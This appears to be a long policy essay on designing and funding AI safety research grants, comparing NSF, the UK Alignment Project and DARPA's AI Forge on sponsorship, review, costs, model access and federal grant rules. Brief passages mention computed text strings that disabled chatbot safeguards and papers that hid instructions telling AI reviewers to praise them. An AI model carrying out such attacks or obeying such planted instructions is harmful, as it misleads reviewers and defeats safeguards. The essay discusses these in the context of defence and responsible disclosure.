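Its best-known test came in the late 1990s, after the EPA relied on two large studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the data, which included confidential medical information. The institute arranged for a separate team to examine the data, and in 2000 that team largely confirmed the original results, which meant that vehicle makers had helped pay for evidence supporting tighter rules.

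One success doesn't prove that the design always works. Because the two sponsors contribute equally, the institute would also lose about half of its main income if either withdrew.

An institute on this model could get half its money from a government and half from several companies, and study AI faults that affect every developer. Finding scientists independent of both would be difficult, because people in AI safety often move between companies, government institutes and nonprofits. AI companies would also have less reason to pay than vehicle makers did. Vehicle makers knew that the EPA would regulate exhaust fumes, so they benefited from evidence that both they and the agency would accept. Federal testing of AI models is voluntary, so American AI companies may see little advantage in paying for findings they can't control.

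### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A program can reduce a sponsor's influence by pooling all contributions, so that no company pays for a particular project and no researcher depends on one company's goodwill. But every winner must then accept every sponsor's money. Critics raised this objection to NSF's partnership with Amazon, and Government Technology reported one critic's concern that researchers who wanted to avoid a conflict of interest would not apply, even to a federal program that suited their work unusually well. NSF could have set aside some of its own money for them. Pooling also does little to limit the influence of a very large donor. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, which AISI would find hard to replace in another round.

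Denying sponsors a vote has little downside, and NSF did so with both Amazon and Open Philanthropy. But companies know things the reviewers don't, such as which experiments their staff tried and never published, so a panel without that knowledge may fund work that a company has already finished. Instead of voting, companies could submit written factual comments, which applicants could answer and the panel could ignore.

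Researchers also need a right to publish. AISI told applicants that it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the funding source and type of project, and advised them to clarify requirements with the funder before releasing results. This could leave a scientist negotiating with the company whose product was at fault. The call could instead promise that no sponsor may block or edit a paper, with an exception for delays, because a company that lends researchers an unreleased model has good reason to want a dangerous flaw fixed before criminals read about it. A short fixed delay would cover most such cases, and someone other than the sponsor would decide whether to extend it.

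A program should publish each sponsor's contribution, separate cash from credits, and list which sponsors supported which awards, so that readers can judge the arrangement. The National Science Foundation (NSF) fell short of this in its partnership with Amazon. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the award budgets on its website include only NSF's share.

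However, people don't always use such information well. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. Readers can also overcorrect. In a 2012 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors read descriptions of invented drug trials and trusted the company-funded ones less, even when the methods were equally rigorous. Readers might likewise trust an excellent alignment paper less because OpenAI had helped pay for it.

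A levy would replace gifts with a compulsory payment, so companies could not threaten to withdraw their money. Britain made this change for gambling in April 2025. Betting companies, which had previously decided how much to donate for research and treatment, now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth going to research through UK Research and Innovation. For AI, a levy of 0.1 percent on $40 billion of sales would raise $40 million, slightly more than the $36 million a year in the earlier grant program example.

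But a levy raises only cash, and a company that resents paying it might stop lending models, computing power and staff time. Revenue from the levy would also grow with the companies' sales, giving the program a financial interest in the success of the industry whose risks it studies. A legislature could avoid that by sending the levy to the general treasury and setting the program's budget separately, but the program would then compete for funding every year.

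## Calling for proposals and choosing among them

Grant programs differ in how much they ask researchers to write when they first apply. NSF's 2023 safety program required a full 15-page proposal from every applicant. The Alignment Project started with a short form, while AI Forge started with a five-page abstract and allowed only one per university. Reviewers can learn more from a longer document, but it takes more work to write, and most applicants will not be funded.

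### Full proposals at NSF

NSF posted its call on February 27, 2023 and set two deadlines, May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. It had no preliminary stage. The 15 pages had to include four sections with set headings:

- Components: the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: what safety means for this system, in plain language, and why it matters there.
- Safety Plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and ways to establish how safe it is.
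- Validation: how the team would test its claims.

NSF's rule was to return without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections, and any larger project that had no plan to experiment on an actual learning system. An administrator can make such checks without understanding the science, which saves reviewers' time, but the checks can also exclude a good idea because its proposal lacks a heading.

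An NSF program officer reads each remaining proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts, who write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or both. They consider its potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society, as well as the four required sections. The experts' ratings are only advice to the program officer, who makes a recommendation to a division director and can argue for an unusual project despite lukewarm reviews.

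NSF tries to reach a decision within six months of the deadline, and its grants office then checks the finances. At the end of October 2023, five months after the first deadline, NSF announced 11 projects. Rejected applicants receive the full reviews without the reviewers' names. If the rejections went out at about the same time, a rejected team had around 11 weeks to rewrite its proposal for the second deadline.

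### The Alignment Project's short form

AISI opened applications for the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025 and closed them six weeks later, on September 10. It held a webinar on August 11 and stopped taking questions on August 13, so applicants who discovered the program later had to rely on the published answers.

In the first-stage form, called an expression of interest, applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also asked for a link to the applicant's career history and up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. A rough cost was enough at this stage, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

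UK AISI's *How to apply* invited independent teams as well as universities, start-ups and nonprofits. But the form had a field for an organization's legal registration number, and only academic institutions, registered nonprofits and companies were eligible. A researcher working alone would probably have needed one of these as a host.

AISI judged the forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver. Some of these criteria are hard for the newcomers the program hoped to attract to meet. A mathematician who has never worked on AI may have an original idea but no relevant track record, and may not be able to name the "clear, tangible outputs" that AISI wanted.

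AISI had one week in its timetable to assess the forms. It received more than 800, and the three written answers alone could have come to nearly a million words. At half an hour per form, ten people would have needed a full working week, with only one person assessing each form. AISI described the response as "extraordinary" and presumably hadn't planned for it.

AISI shortlisted 101 applicants. It planned to give each one four weeks to write a full proposal and budget with help from a research sponsor, who was one of its experts. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals. AISI planned to announce its decisions between November 5 and 19, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline.

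The 60 awards were publicly announced on February 20, 2026, according to a government notice reposted by Granted AI, a grants website. That was just over five months after the deadline, about as long as NSF had taken. Slow reviewing may explain only part of the delay, because some winners may have heard earlier and AISI was bringing in new funders during those months.

The UK AI Security Institute promised another round for summer 2026 but later withdrew the commitment, so applicants who had saved a rejected idea for that round could not resubmit it to the program. NSF avoided this problem by putting both deadlines in its original call.

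### What the two stages cost applicants

About 12.6 percent of the Alignment Project's applicants passed the first stage, and 59 percent of those passed the second, for an overall success rate of 7.5 percent. The estimate of applicants' total time below is based on 800 applications and assumes that a first-stage form takes 3 working days and a full proposal takes 15.

| | Number | Assumed days each | Total working days |
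|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage forms | 800 | 3 | 2,400 |
| Full proposals | 101 | 15 | 1,515 |
| Both stages | | | 3,915 |
| Full proposals from everyone | 800 | 15 | 12,000 |

The two-stage process therefore took about 65 days of applicants' time for each project funded, compared with 200 if everyone had written a full proposal. If a day of a researcher's time is worth £400, the total across all funded projects was £1.6 million instead of £4.8 million, in a program that awarded £27 million.

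Fifteen days may be too low. In a 2015 survey of American astronomers and psychologists, Ted and Courtney von Hippel found that a federal proposal took its lead researcher an average of 116 hours and the other researchers 55, or about 21 working days in total. Danielle Herbert and colleagues found an average of 34 days for proposals to Australia's main medical research funder in 2012. At 34 days per full proposal, two stages would have taken about 5,800 days and a single stage 27,200.

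The comparison also assumes that all 800 would have applied if they had needed to write a full proposal, and many wouldn't have. At 15 days per proposal, a single-stage competition with 261 applicants would have taken applicants as much time in total as AISI's two stages. Requiring a long proposal discourages people with weak ideas, but also busy researchers and newcomers to the field who doubt their chances.

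Keeping the shortlist small also saves applicants work, because those rejected early don't have to write full proposals. If AISI had invited 400 full proposals for the same 60 awards, the total would have risen to 8,400 days, and only 15 percent of those invited would have won.

### One abstract per university

DARPA published AI Forge's request for information on June 1, 2026, with responses due June 22, and the first competition closed by late August.

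Each university that joined the program's forum could submit one abstract per round, addressing one research challenge. If a university sent several, only the first that met the rules would count, according to GovSignals. The abstract could be up to five pages long, and the package also included a signed letter from the university, résumés for key staff, a cost estimate and a disclosure of existing intellectual property.

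Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents, and needs approval before the pitch stage. This could be a considerable burden for an AI laboratory with many foreign students.

The Governing Council chooses the winners after a Pitch Day, where a lead or co-lead researcher from each invited team presents the project in person or by video. Teams may also have to submit a further written proposal, since the instructions mention a "Pitch and Proposal Phase". Another DARPA office required full applications, by invitation only, for its awards of up to $400,000. Abstracts were due on October 27, 2025 and full applications on January 14, 2026, according to the University of Illinois' *DARPA Defense Sciences Office Pitch Day*.

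The forum has 129 universities and each may submit only one abstract, so the council has at most 645 pages to read. But this leaves much of the choosing to the universities. If ten laboratories at one university want to apply, a vice president may have to reject nine before anyone at DARPA sees them. There is no public record of how much time those nine spent or why they were rejected, and an administrator may prefer a famous professor to a newcomer with a better idea.

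A pitch lets the council ask questions that a written proposal doesn't answer, but it favors confident speakers. In experiments that Alison Wood Brooks and colleagues published in 2014, people were more likely to choose a business pitch when a man's voice narrated it than when a woman's voice read the same script. Scientists may be less susceptible to this bias than investors, but a program could reduce the risk by having the judges score the written abstract before Pitch Day.

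Losing teams can try again in the second round, whose schedule GovSignals promised for October 23.

| | NSF, first deadline | Alignment Project | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First document | 15-page proposal | Form with up to 1,200 words in its main answers | Five-page abstract |
| Limit on applications | One per person | None in the published rules | One per university |
| Final judges | NSF officials, advised by outside experts | Expert reviewers, a moderation board and the funders | Governing Council |
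| Planned time from deadline to decision | Six months | Eight to ten weeks | Not announced |
| Time from deadline to public announcement | Five months | Just over five months | No active projects listed after the round closed |

### How well reviewers judge proposals

In a 2018 study that imitated peer review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues gave 25 real cancer research applications to 43 reviewers. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another, and they would probably have agreed more if some had been much weaker.

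Pier's team used ratings from before the panels met. In an earlier paper from the same project, they found that discussion made ratings more alike within each panel but less alike between panels, so a panel can be confident in a decision that another panel would have reversed.

In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested its reviewing by sending 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23 percent of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. This was only somewhat better than chance, since drawing lots at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement about roughly 35 percent. A grant proposal is probably harder to judge than a finished paper, because nobody has done the research yet.

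Danielle Li and Leila Agha found more encouraging results when they compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with the research that followed. In their 2015 paper, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. The association remained after they accounted for the scientists' earlier records and universities, so the reviewers weren't merely recognizing famous names.

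A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the grants with scores in the top 20 percent and found that the scores were poor predictors of which would be productive. Both results can be right, because a pattern across 100,000 grants can be real and still be nearly useless to an official choosing between the 60th and 61st proposals. Both analyses covered only funded grants, so neither shows what the rejected scientists would have done with funding.

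Citations are an uncertain measure for a safety program. A company might quietly fix a dangerous fault because of a paper that few academics cite.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but can't reliably rank good ones, an agency could use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes choose a few outstanding ones to fund, and the agency draws lots among the remaining proposals to allocate the rest of the money.

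For more than a decade, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants and reported in 2020 that 63 percent of the 126 who replied accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent supported one for other kinds of grants. People who had won were more enthusiastic. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals, which weakens the common argument that lotteries save applicants time.

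In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began choosing by lottery among small-grant applications that met its quality standard. It has reported more applications and a wider range of winners. Trials of such lotteries have mostly measured who applies, who wins and what applicants think of the process. They don't show whether lottery winners do better or worse research than the people a panel would have chosen.

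The Alignment Project could have used a partial lottery at its second stage. For example, reviewers might have picked the 30 best of the 101 full proposals, rejected the 20 weakest, and drawn another 30 winners at random from the remaining 51. That would have spared them from arguing over the proposals they were least able to rank. But AISI had already paid for expert help with each of the 101 proposals and might reasonably have wanted to use what the sponsors had learned.

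A lottery for AI safety grants would also need a careful check for hazards before the draw. A project to build a tool that removes a model's safeguards may be well designed and still be wrong to fund by chance. The lottery would need a strict limit on applications per applicant, because each extra application raises the applicant's chance of winning.

### Reviewers in a small field

Another advantage of having two stages is that the funder needs fewer reviewers. To get three reviews of each of the Alignment Project's 800 forms, with nobody doing more than six, AISI would have needed 400 reviewers. Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, and many of them must have been applicants. Getting three reviews of each shortlisted proposal would require only about 50 people.

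In such a small field, most qualified reviewers will know some of the applicants. NSF required every proposal to include a numbered list of everyone involved, including unpaid collaborators, so that its staff could spot conflicts of interest. Applicants could also name people they didn't want NSF to use as reviewers. AISI kept its research sponsors separate from the final panel, which makes sense because someone who has spent four weeks improving a proposal will want it to win.

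Excluding every reviewer with a connection to a proposal could make decisions worse. In a 2017 study of NIH panels, Li found that reviewers were better informed about proposals in their own area but also biased in favor of them. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. In 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite bias at a medical school. When they randomly assigned 15 proposals to 142 reviewers, the reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and to very novel ones. Because the bias can run in either direction, an agency can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

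A grant program could let an applicant's well-informed colleagues comment on the facts without scoring the proposal. It could also find reviewers in neighboring fields. A cryptographer can check whether a security claim makes sense, and a statistician can judge a plan for measuring rare failures, even if neither has views about alignment.

Disagreements about research agendas are harder to handle. Some safety researchers expect to learn a lot by examining the internal states of today's models, while others think only mathematical guarantees will hold for much more capable systems. A reviewer from either camp may give a well-designed project a low score because they think its approach is pointless. If one proposal gets 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 and another gets 7 from all three reviewers, a panel that ranks by average score will fund the second over the first, even though two reviewers strongly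 favored the first.

Denmark's Villum Foundation deals with this in one of its programs by letting each reviewer secure funding for an application that the others don't like. A program manager at DARPA has similar power over a whole program. AISI or NSF could instead decide in advance how much money each research agenda gets and have people who take that agenda seriously compare the proposals within it. The agency would then have to defend its choice of agendas openly, which seems better than letting the choice depend on which reviewers happen to be available.

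### Applications written with AI

In July 2025, NIH warned that some scientists were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not consider proposals that AI had substantially developed.

Short forms are especially easy to write with AI. If AI cut the work on AISI's form from three days to half a day, and the number of forms rose from 800 to 3,200, applicants would spend less time in total. But if two people each spent an hour reading every form, AISI's reading time would grow from 1,600 hours to 6,400, about four years of one person's work. With 60 awards, the success rate would fall below 2 percent.

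AI also makes good writing less informative. A clear, well-organized proposal used to suggest that its writer had thought hard about the problem, but now it may show only that the writer used a good model. Reviewers may respond by giving more weight to past publications, which would hurt newcomers. Banning AI help would be hard to enforce and would take away a useful tool from scientists who don't write easily in English.

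Limits on the number of applications are easier to enforce. NSF's limit of one proposal per person per deadline works whether or not a machine wrote the proposal, and it harms junior researchers less than AI Forge's limit of one per university. Interviews would help at the second stage, because applicants who didn't understand their proposals would find it difficult to hide that. Having three people interview each of 101 shortlisted applicants for half an hour would take about 150 hours of staff time.

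Agencies will be tempted to use AI to read the applications too. In December 2023, NSF told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved, because the ideas in them are confidential. Applicants could also manipulate an AI reviewer. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Applicants to an AI safety program include experts on tricking language models, so letting a model make the first cut unsupervised would be especially risky.

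### Signs of a bad call

A call has gone wrong if it attracts too few good proposals. ARIA had this problem with the competition it stopped in 2025, when its program director expected to reject every team. Officials can spot the problem by having reviewers decide whether each proposal deserves funding before telling them how many awards the budget allows.

A call may draw few applications because the topic is too narrow, the deadline is too short or the award is too small to justify the work of applying. Researchers who started an application and gave up are the best people to ask about the reason, but few funders ask them.

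A large number of unsuitable applications also suggests that the instructions were unclear. AISI told researchers who weren't sure whether their work was in scope to apply anyway. This is welcoming, but each of them might spend three days on an application that has no chance. If clearer instructions had put off 200 of the 800 applicants, about 600 working days would have been saved.

Another sign is that the money keeps going to the same people. NSF's 11 projects involved 15 institutions, with the University of Pennsylvania, Berkeley and the University of Illinois each taking part in two. That is a reasonable spread for a first round. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, and its winners came from eight. The best proposals may have come from those eight, or researchers there may have known better what AISI wanted to see in a proposal.

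AISI could compare how newcomers did at each stage. If they mostly failed on the short form, but those who passed it did as well as established researchers on the full proposal, the form is probably the problem. Newcomers who fail even after four weeks with a sponsor may need training more than another call for proposals.

The field can also change between a call and its awards. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks after NSF posted its 2023 call. Of the 11 projects NSF announced that October, only two were mainly about generative AI. The others mostly concerned robots, vehicles, power systems and general methods for safe learning. These subjects are worthwhile, and some of the methods may apply to language models, but the call's wording and long list of requirements suited researchers who already worked on systems like robots and vehicles.

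AI Forge tries to avoid this by revising its challenges every six months, though this means some applicants have to start again. An agency with a slower process could ask each winner, just before signing, what has changed since they applied and whether somebody has already answered their research question.

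## Setting the terms of an award

A project can't start until the funder, or an intermediary such as Riverside Research, signs an agreement with the researcher's institution. The agreement sets out what the money can buy, who can work on the project, who owns the results and when the funder can stop paying. Two $1 million awards can buy quite different amounts of research depending on these terms.

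### Salaries and other direct costs

According to GovSignals, an AI Forge team can budget for the usual costs of a university project: faculty and postdoctoral salaries, students' stipends and tuition, undergraduate pay, travel and subcontractors. It can also pay the university to release a professor from teaching. That matters because the lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project, about two and a half months a year, while NSF normally pays for no more than two months of a professor's salary a year across all its grants.

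Matching what AI companies pay is much harder. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, usually plus shares. An American postdoc typically earns $60,000 to $80,000. A larger grant doesn't close the gap by itself, because agencies generally pay people at their normal university salary. A funder could allow supplements, but few universities would want one postdoc to earn four times as much as the others in the laboratory. A grant program can compete more cheaply by offering time away from teaching, enough computing power, and freedom to publish.

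### Indirect costs

Indirect costs, or overhead, pay for the buildings, accountants, libraries and other general expenses that a project shares with the rest of its institution. Each large American university negotiates a rate with the federal government, often between 50 and 60 percent. The university adds this percentage to the direct costs of the research, so a 55 percent rate takes about 35 percent of the total award. If the rate applies to all direct costs, then:

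money for research = total award ÷ (1 + indirect-cost rate)

The table shows this for a $1 million award, assuming that a junior researcher costs $125,000 a year, including benefits and travel.

| Indirect-cost rate | Money for research | Indirect costs | Years of one researcher's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | $909,000 | $91,000 | 7.3 |
| 15% | $870,000 | $130,000 | 7.0 |
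| 40% | $714,000 | $286,000 | 5.7 |
| 55% | $645,000 | $355,000 | 5.2 |

At 55 percent, the same award would pay for less than two years of a $300,000 company salary plus 25 percent for benefits.

The table slightly overstates the effect of a high rate because universities usually leave tuition, expensive equipment and most of any large subcontract out of the calculation. If these items made up $200,000 of the project's costs, the team would have $716,000 for research at the 55 percent rate instead of $645,000.

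In 2025, NIH, NSF and the Energy and Defense Departments each tried to cap indirect costs at 15 percent. On a $1 million award, cutting the rate from 55 to 15 percent would free about $224,000 for research. But the university would still have to heat the building and pay the accountants. It might cover these costs with tuition income or donations, charge some of them directly to the project, or do less research. The gain to science would therefore be smaller than the table implies, and could be negative.

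Universities sued, and federal courts blocked all four caps. In the Pentagon case, the judge also ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 of a university association's legal fees (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research*). In January 2026, Congress told certain agencies to keep applying negotiated rates as they had in fiscal 2024 and barred them from using fiscal 2026 money to change those rates.

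The caps failed, but complaints about the old system remain. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cites government reports going back to 1992 that describe it as complex and hard for outsiders to check. Congress agreed that the system needed more transparency. University groups have proposed an alternative, but critics think it is still too complicated.

Schmidt Sciences requires indirect costs at or below 10 percent. Universities can accept such terms from a foundation partly because federal grants help pay for the buildings used by the researchers it funds. A government that supplies much of a university's research money can't assume that someone else will cover the remaining indirect costs. The need for indirect funding also varies by project, since a theorist with a laptop uses few shared facilities, while a team that stores an unreleased model needs guarded computers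 and security staff.

AI Forge's first-round limit of $1.5 million includes indirect costs. A university with a 55 percent indirect cost rate would have about $968,000 for research, and one with a 40 percent rate would have about $1.07 million. A limit on direct costs would give both universities the same research budget but make the funder's total spending harder to predict.

### Computing and access to models

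A team with $645,000 for research may have little left for computing after paying salaries. It may also need model access that grant money cannot buy. The questions it can study depend on the kind of access it gets.

| What the team has | What it can study | What it still can't study |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for sending questions to a company's model | How the model behaves, and which attacks work on it | The internal states that produce the behavior |
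| A model whose developer has published its weights, plus rented processors | Internal states, and the effects of altering or retraining the model | Whether the findings apply to stronger models that companies keep private |
| Training data and copies saved during training | When a fault appeared and what probably caused it | Whether a different training method would have prevented it |
| Enough computing power to train a large model repeatedly | The effect of changing one part of the training | Anything that depends on a company's secret methods |

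Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to examine its internal states. Schmidt Sciences ran a 2026 funding call for ways to detect and reduce deception, and wanted methods that outperformed any without access to the weights. A university team with only chatbot credits could have measured deception but could hardly have met that condition.

AI Forge budgets for cloud computing separately from the main project, so a team doesn't have to choose between hiring a researcher and getting more processors. Applicants must itemize and justify the computing they need, but there is no fixed ceiling, so they have little reason to ask for less, and judges may struggle to compare a modest request with an ambitious one. The first round provides cloud services instead of equipment for universities to run themselves. That should be enough to study models with published weights,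 but credits for a private model may give researchers access only to its answers.

Schmidt Sciences lets applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own machines. Free computing time can save an award more than the computing would cost to buy, because universities can charge overhead on the purchase. At a 55 percent overhead rate, $100,000 of cloud services can use $155,000 of an award, although some universities exempt cloud services from overhead.

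Public computing gives researchers computing power that no single AI company controls. Under the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, researchers applied for computing separately from their grants, so a team could win a grant without the computing, or the reverse. A safety program could avoid that problem by reserving part of the resource for its grantees. The resource wouldn't solve the problem of access to private models, because the companies that contributed to the pilot, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, decided what to offer.

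If a project depends on a company's model, the project's agreement should guarantee access to the same version until the work ends. Otherwise the company may replace the model halfway through, and nobody will be able to repeat the early experiments. Researchers also need permission to attack the model. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. A government negotiating for 60 teams is more likely to get that promise than one professor.

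### Who can take part

AI Forge accepts applications only from US universities and military academies. It vets foreign participants, and only citizens and permanent residents can be a project's official leader or co-leader. Someone on an H-1B work visa can still be the technical lead, but the person who directs the experiments might then be unable to present them on Pitch Day.

The rules also exclude national laboratories and other federally funded research centers, even as partners. This keeps the money in universities but shuts out some of the government's most experienced specialists in secure computing. Companies and consultants can join a university team if Riverside Research approves, and a nonprofit safety group might be able to join the same way.

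The Alignment Project accepts universities that can receive money from their own country's main research funder. The UK AI Security Institute requires nonprofits to be registered in their home country. Companies are also eligible, but must accept extra terms from the project's funders. These rules allow British money to go to the best proposal wherever its author works, and published methods for controlling AI are useful in Britain even if they were developed abroad.

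Restrictions make more sense when a project uses secret information or an unreleased model. They are harder to justify for AI Forge's current projects, which are limited to fundamental research, because foreign governments can read the resulting papers anyway. The Pentagon may still want to protect the work before publication, or build a group of American experts it can later hire for classified projects. A program without those aims could open its theory grants to everyone and check only the people who will handle sensitive material.

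### Ownership and open-source licenses

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities can normally own inventions they make with federal research money and sell licenses to companies. AI Forge asks them to give up much of that income. In its June request for information, DARPA told universities not to respond if they couldn't accept shared intellectual property.

AI Forge encourages the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software without paying. A university can use a similar license if the government approves. DARPA's June notice had given the MIT license as its example. The MIT license is about as permissive, but Apache 2.0 also expressly licenses the contributors' patents on the software, so a company has less reason to fear a patent lawsuit. Each team must disclose any earlier intellectual property its project uses, which should stop it from releasing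 a free tool that works only with expensive software.

Open licenses suit safety research because a method prevents more harm if every developer can use it. They also let other scientists check the work. But somebody has to maintain the software after the award ends, and a start-up without exclusive rights may not find investors to pay for that. A funder could set aside a little money for maintenance, perhaps after seeing which tools people use.

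### Findings that could help attackers

Open publication is riskier when the result is a way to attack a model. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used models with published weights to compute strings of text that disabled a model's safeguards. The same strings worked on several companies' private chatbots. The researchers told the companies before publishing the method. Their paper helped other scientists study defenses, but it also showed attackers how to carry out the attack.

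An award should specify whom researchers must warn before they publish a flaw in an AI system, how long they must wait, and who settles disagreements. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That deadline works for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the developer can't repair their copies. In that case, the team could publish evidence that the flaw exists and share the working attack only with people who are building defenses.

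A requirement to release all software needs an exception for such attacks. GovSignals' answers to AI Forge applicants don't mention one, although adversarial robustness is one of the program's main subjects.

American export rules largely exempt research that scientists are free to publish. If a university gives the agency a general power to block papers, it may lose that exemption and need a government license before some foreign students can join the project. The agency could instead restrict only a narrow category, such as working code that defeats a named safeguard, and leave everything else to the researchers.

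### Length and payment

AI Forge's awards last 12 months. A year is enough to test a clear idea with people who already work in the laboratory. But if the professor needs four months to hire a postdoc, a third of the project is over before that person starts, compared with a ninth of a three-year project. Short awards therefore favor large, established groups and can't support a doctoral student through a whole degree.

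In its call for proposals on deception, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years and let applicants choose the budget and length separately. A theorist could spend $300,000 over three years, and an experimental team could spend $1 million in one. Letting applicants choose the length seems more sensible than fixing it in a field with such different kinds of work, although the funder has to manage projects that end at different times.

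The timing of payments matters most to small organizations. Suppose a nonprofit is awarded $1 million for a two-year project and spends it evenly at about $42,000 a month. If the funder pays $250,000 after each six-month milestone, the nonprofit must first find $250,000 of its own. If it reaches the first milestone three months late, it will need another $125,000. A university can usually cover its expenses until the payment arrives, but a new safety group may have to close.

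Fixed installments remove that danger, but the funder may keep paying for a project that has stalled. In most federal grants, the recipient instead claims its expenses as they arise, so officials can see what was spent but learn little about whether the research is going well. For exploratory work, a funder could pay expenses or installments and hold back the last 5 or 10 percent until the team releases its data and code. The researchers control both of those tasks, unlike a scientific breakthrough.

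### The proposed federal grants rule

Most federal grants follow a common set of requirements called the Uniform Guidance, which OMB proposed to rewrite on May 29, 2026. The proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), would affect almost every term discussed above except indirect-cost rates, which OMB left unchanged because of Congress's restrictions.

| Subject | Present practice | Proposed rule |
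|---|---|---|
| Final choice of awards | Officials, usually advised by outside experts | Political appointees must also check awards against the president's priorities |
| Ending an award early | Possible if it no longer serves program goals or agency priorities | Possible whenever the agency finds that ending it is in the agency's interest |
| Publication fees | Generally allowed | Only if a law requires them or the agency approves in advance |
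| Attending conferences | Generally allowed | Only if the award's terms expressly approve it |
| Awards of a fixed sum | Allowed | Only if a law authorizes them |
| Work with certain foreign countries and organizations | Restricted at some agencies | No federal money without legal authority or an agency exception |

OMB argues that agencies need more control because earlier grants paid for wasteful or politically slanted work, including "AI-powered social media censorship tools". An appointee could put research on how AI spreads false information in the same category. Funding for research on controlling AI agents is probably safer while the White House's AI plan calls for that work, but a later administration could have other priorities.

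The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already terminated billions of dollars in grants, often under the existing termination clause. The new wording would make such terminations harder to challenge. An agency would have to give only a brief reason, and it wouldn't have to offer a hearing unless another law required one. It would generally reimburse costs up to the termination date and could allow some later ones. A university that had promised a doctoral student four years of support might have to fund the remaining years itself.

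In its formal response, *FAS Comment RE*, the Federation of American Scientists asked for 90 days' notice, specific evidence for each termination and a right to appeal. It also warned that the text is unclear about whether the new rules would apply to existing awards when an agency releases their next installment. If they did, expenses in an approved budget might no longer be allowed.

The federation estimated that NSF's research awards generate $125 million to $185 million in publication costs a year. It also pointed out that NSF's draft guidance disallows these costs in one place and permits them in another. This change would probably hurt AI safety researchers less than biologists, because many machine learning papers appear free online. The conference rule would hurt them more, because their field publishes much of its best work at conferences, and a team signing an award can't know which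 conference will accept a paper two years later.

The foreign-collaboration ban would apply only to "covered" countries and organizations, so researchers could probably still work with British or Canadian scientists. The federation thinks the definition is too vague and that universities would avoid harmless partnerships for fear of losing money. It prefers rules that require researchers to disclose foreign ties. OMB would let agency heads make exceptions, and researchers could still use money from other sources.

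Parts of the proposal would help newcomers. OMB encourages short statements of interest before full proposals, funding calls in plain language, and awards that last several years. But a multi-year award offers less security if the agency can end it whenever its priorities change. The proposal would also drop fixed-sum awards, which OMB says hinder oversight. Losing them would make grants harder for small groups to manage, because an agency can pay a fixed-sum award without examining every expense.

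The rule covers grants and cooperative agreements but not procurement contracts, so whether it applies to AI Forge depends on the form of DARPA's agreement with Riverside Research. It would almost certainly apply to grants from a new NSF safety program.

OMB wanted the rule to take effect by October 1, 2026. It received nearly half a million comments, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then blocked the rule until December 11 in a stopgap spending law that the president signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, though members were voting mainly to keep the government open.

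By December 7, Congress had not extended the block. Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats supported an extension, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it finishes reviewing the comments. The rule generally couldn't take effect until 30 days after publication, in January 2027 at the earliest.

An agency planning a safety program can write publication costs and a set number of conference trips into each award now, before the proposed rule is decided, and let the team choose the conferences later. Current rules allow this, and the proposed rule probably would too if the agency gave its approval in advance.

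## Checking results and deciding whether to continue

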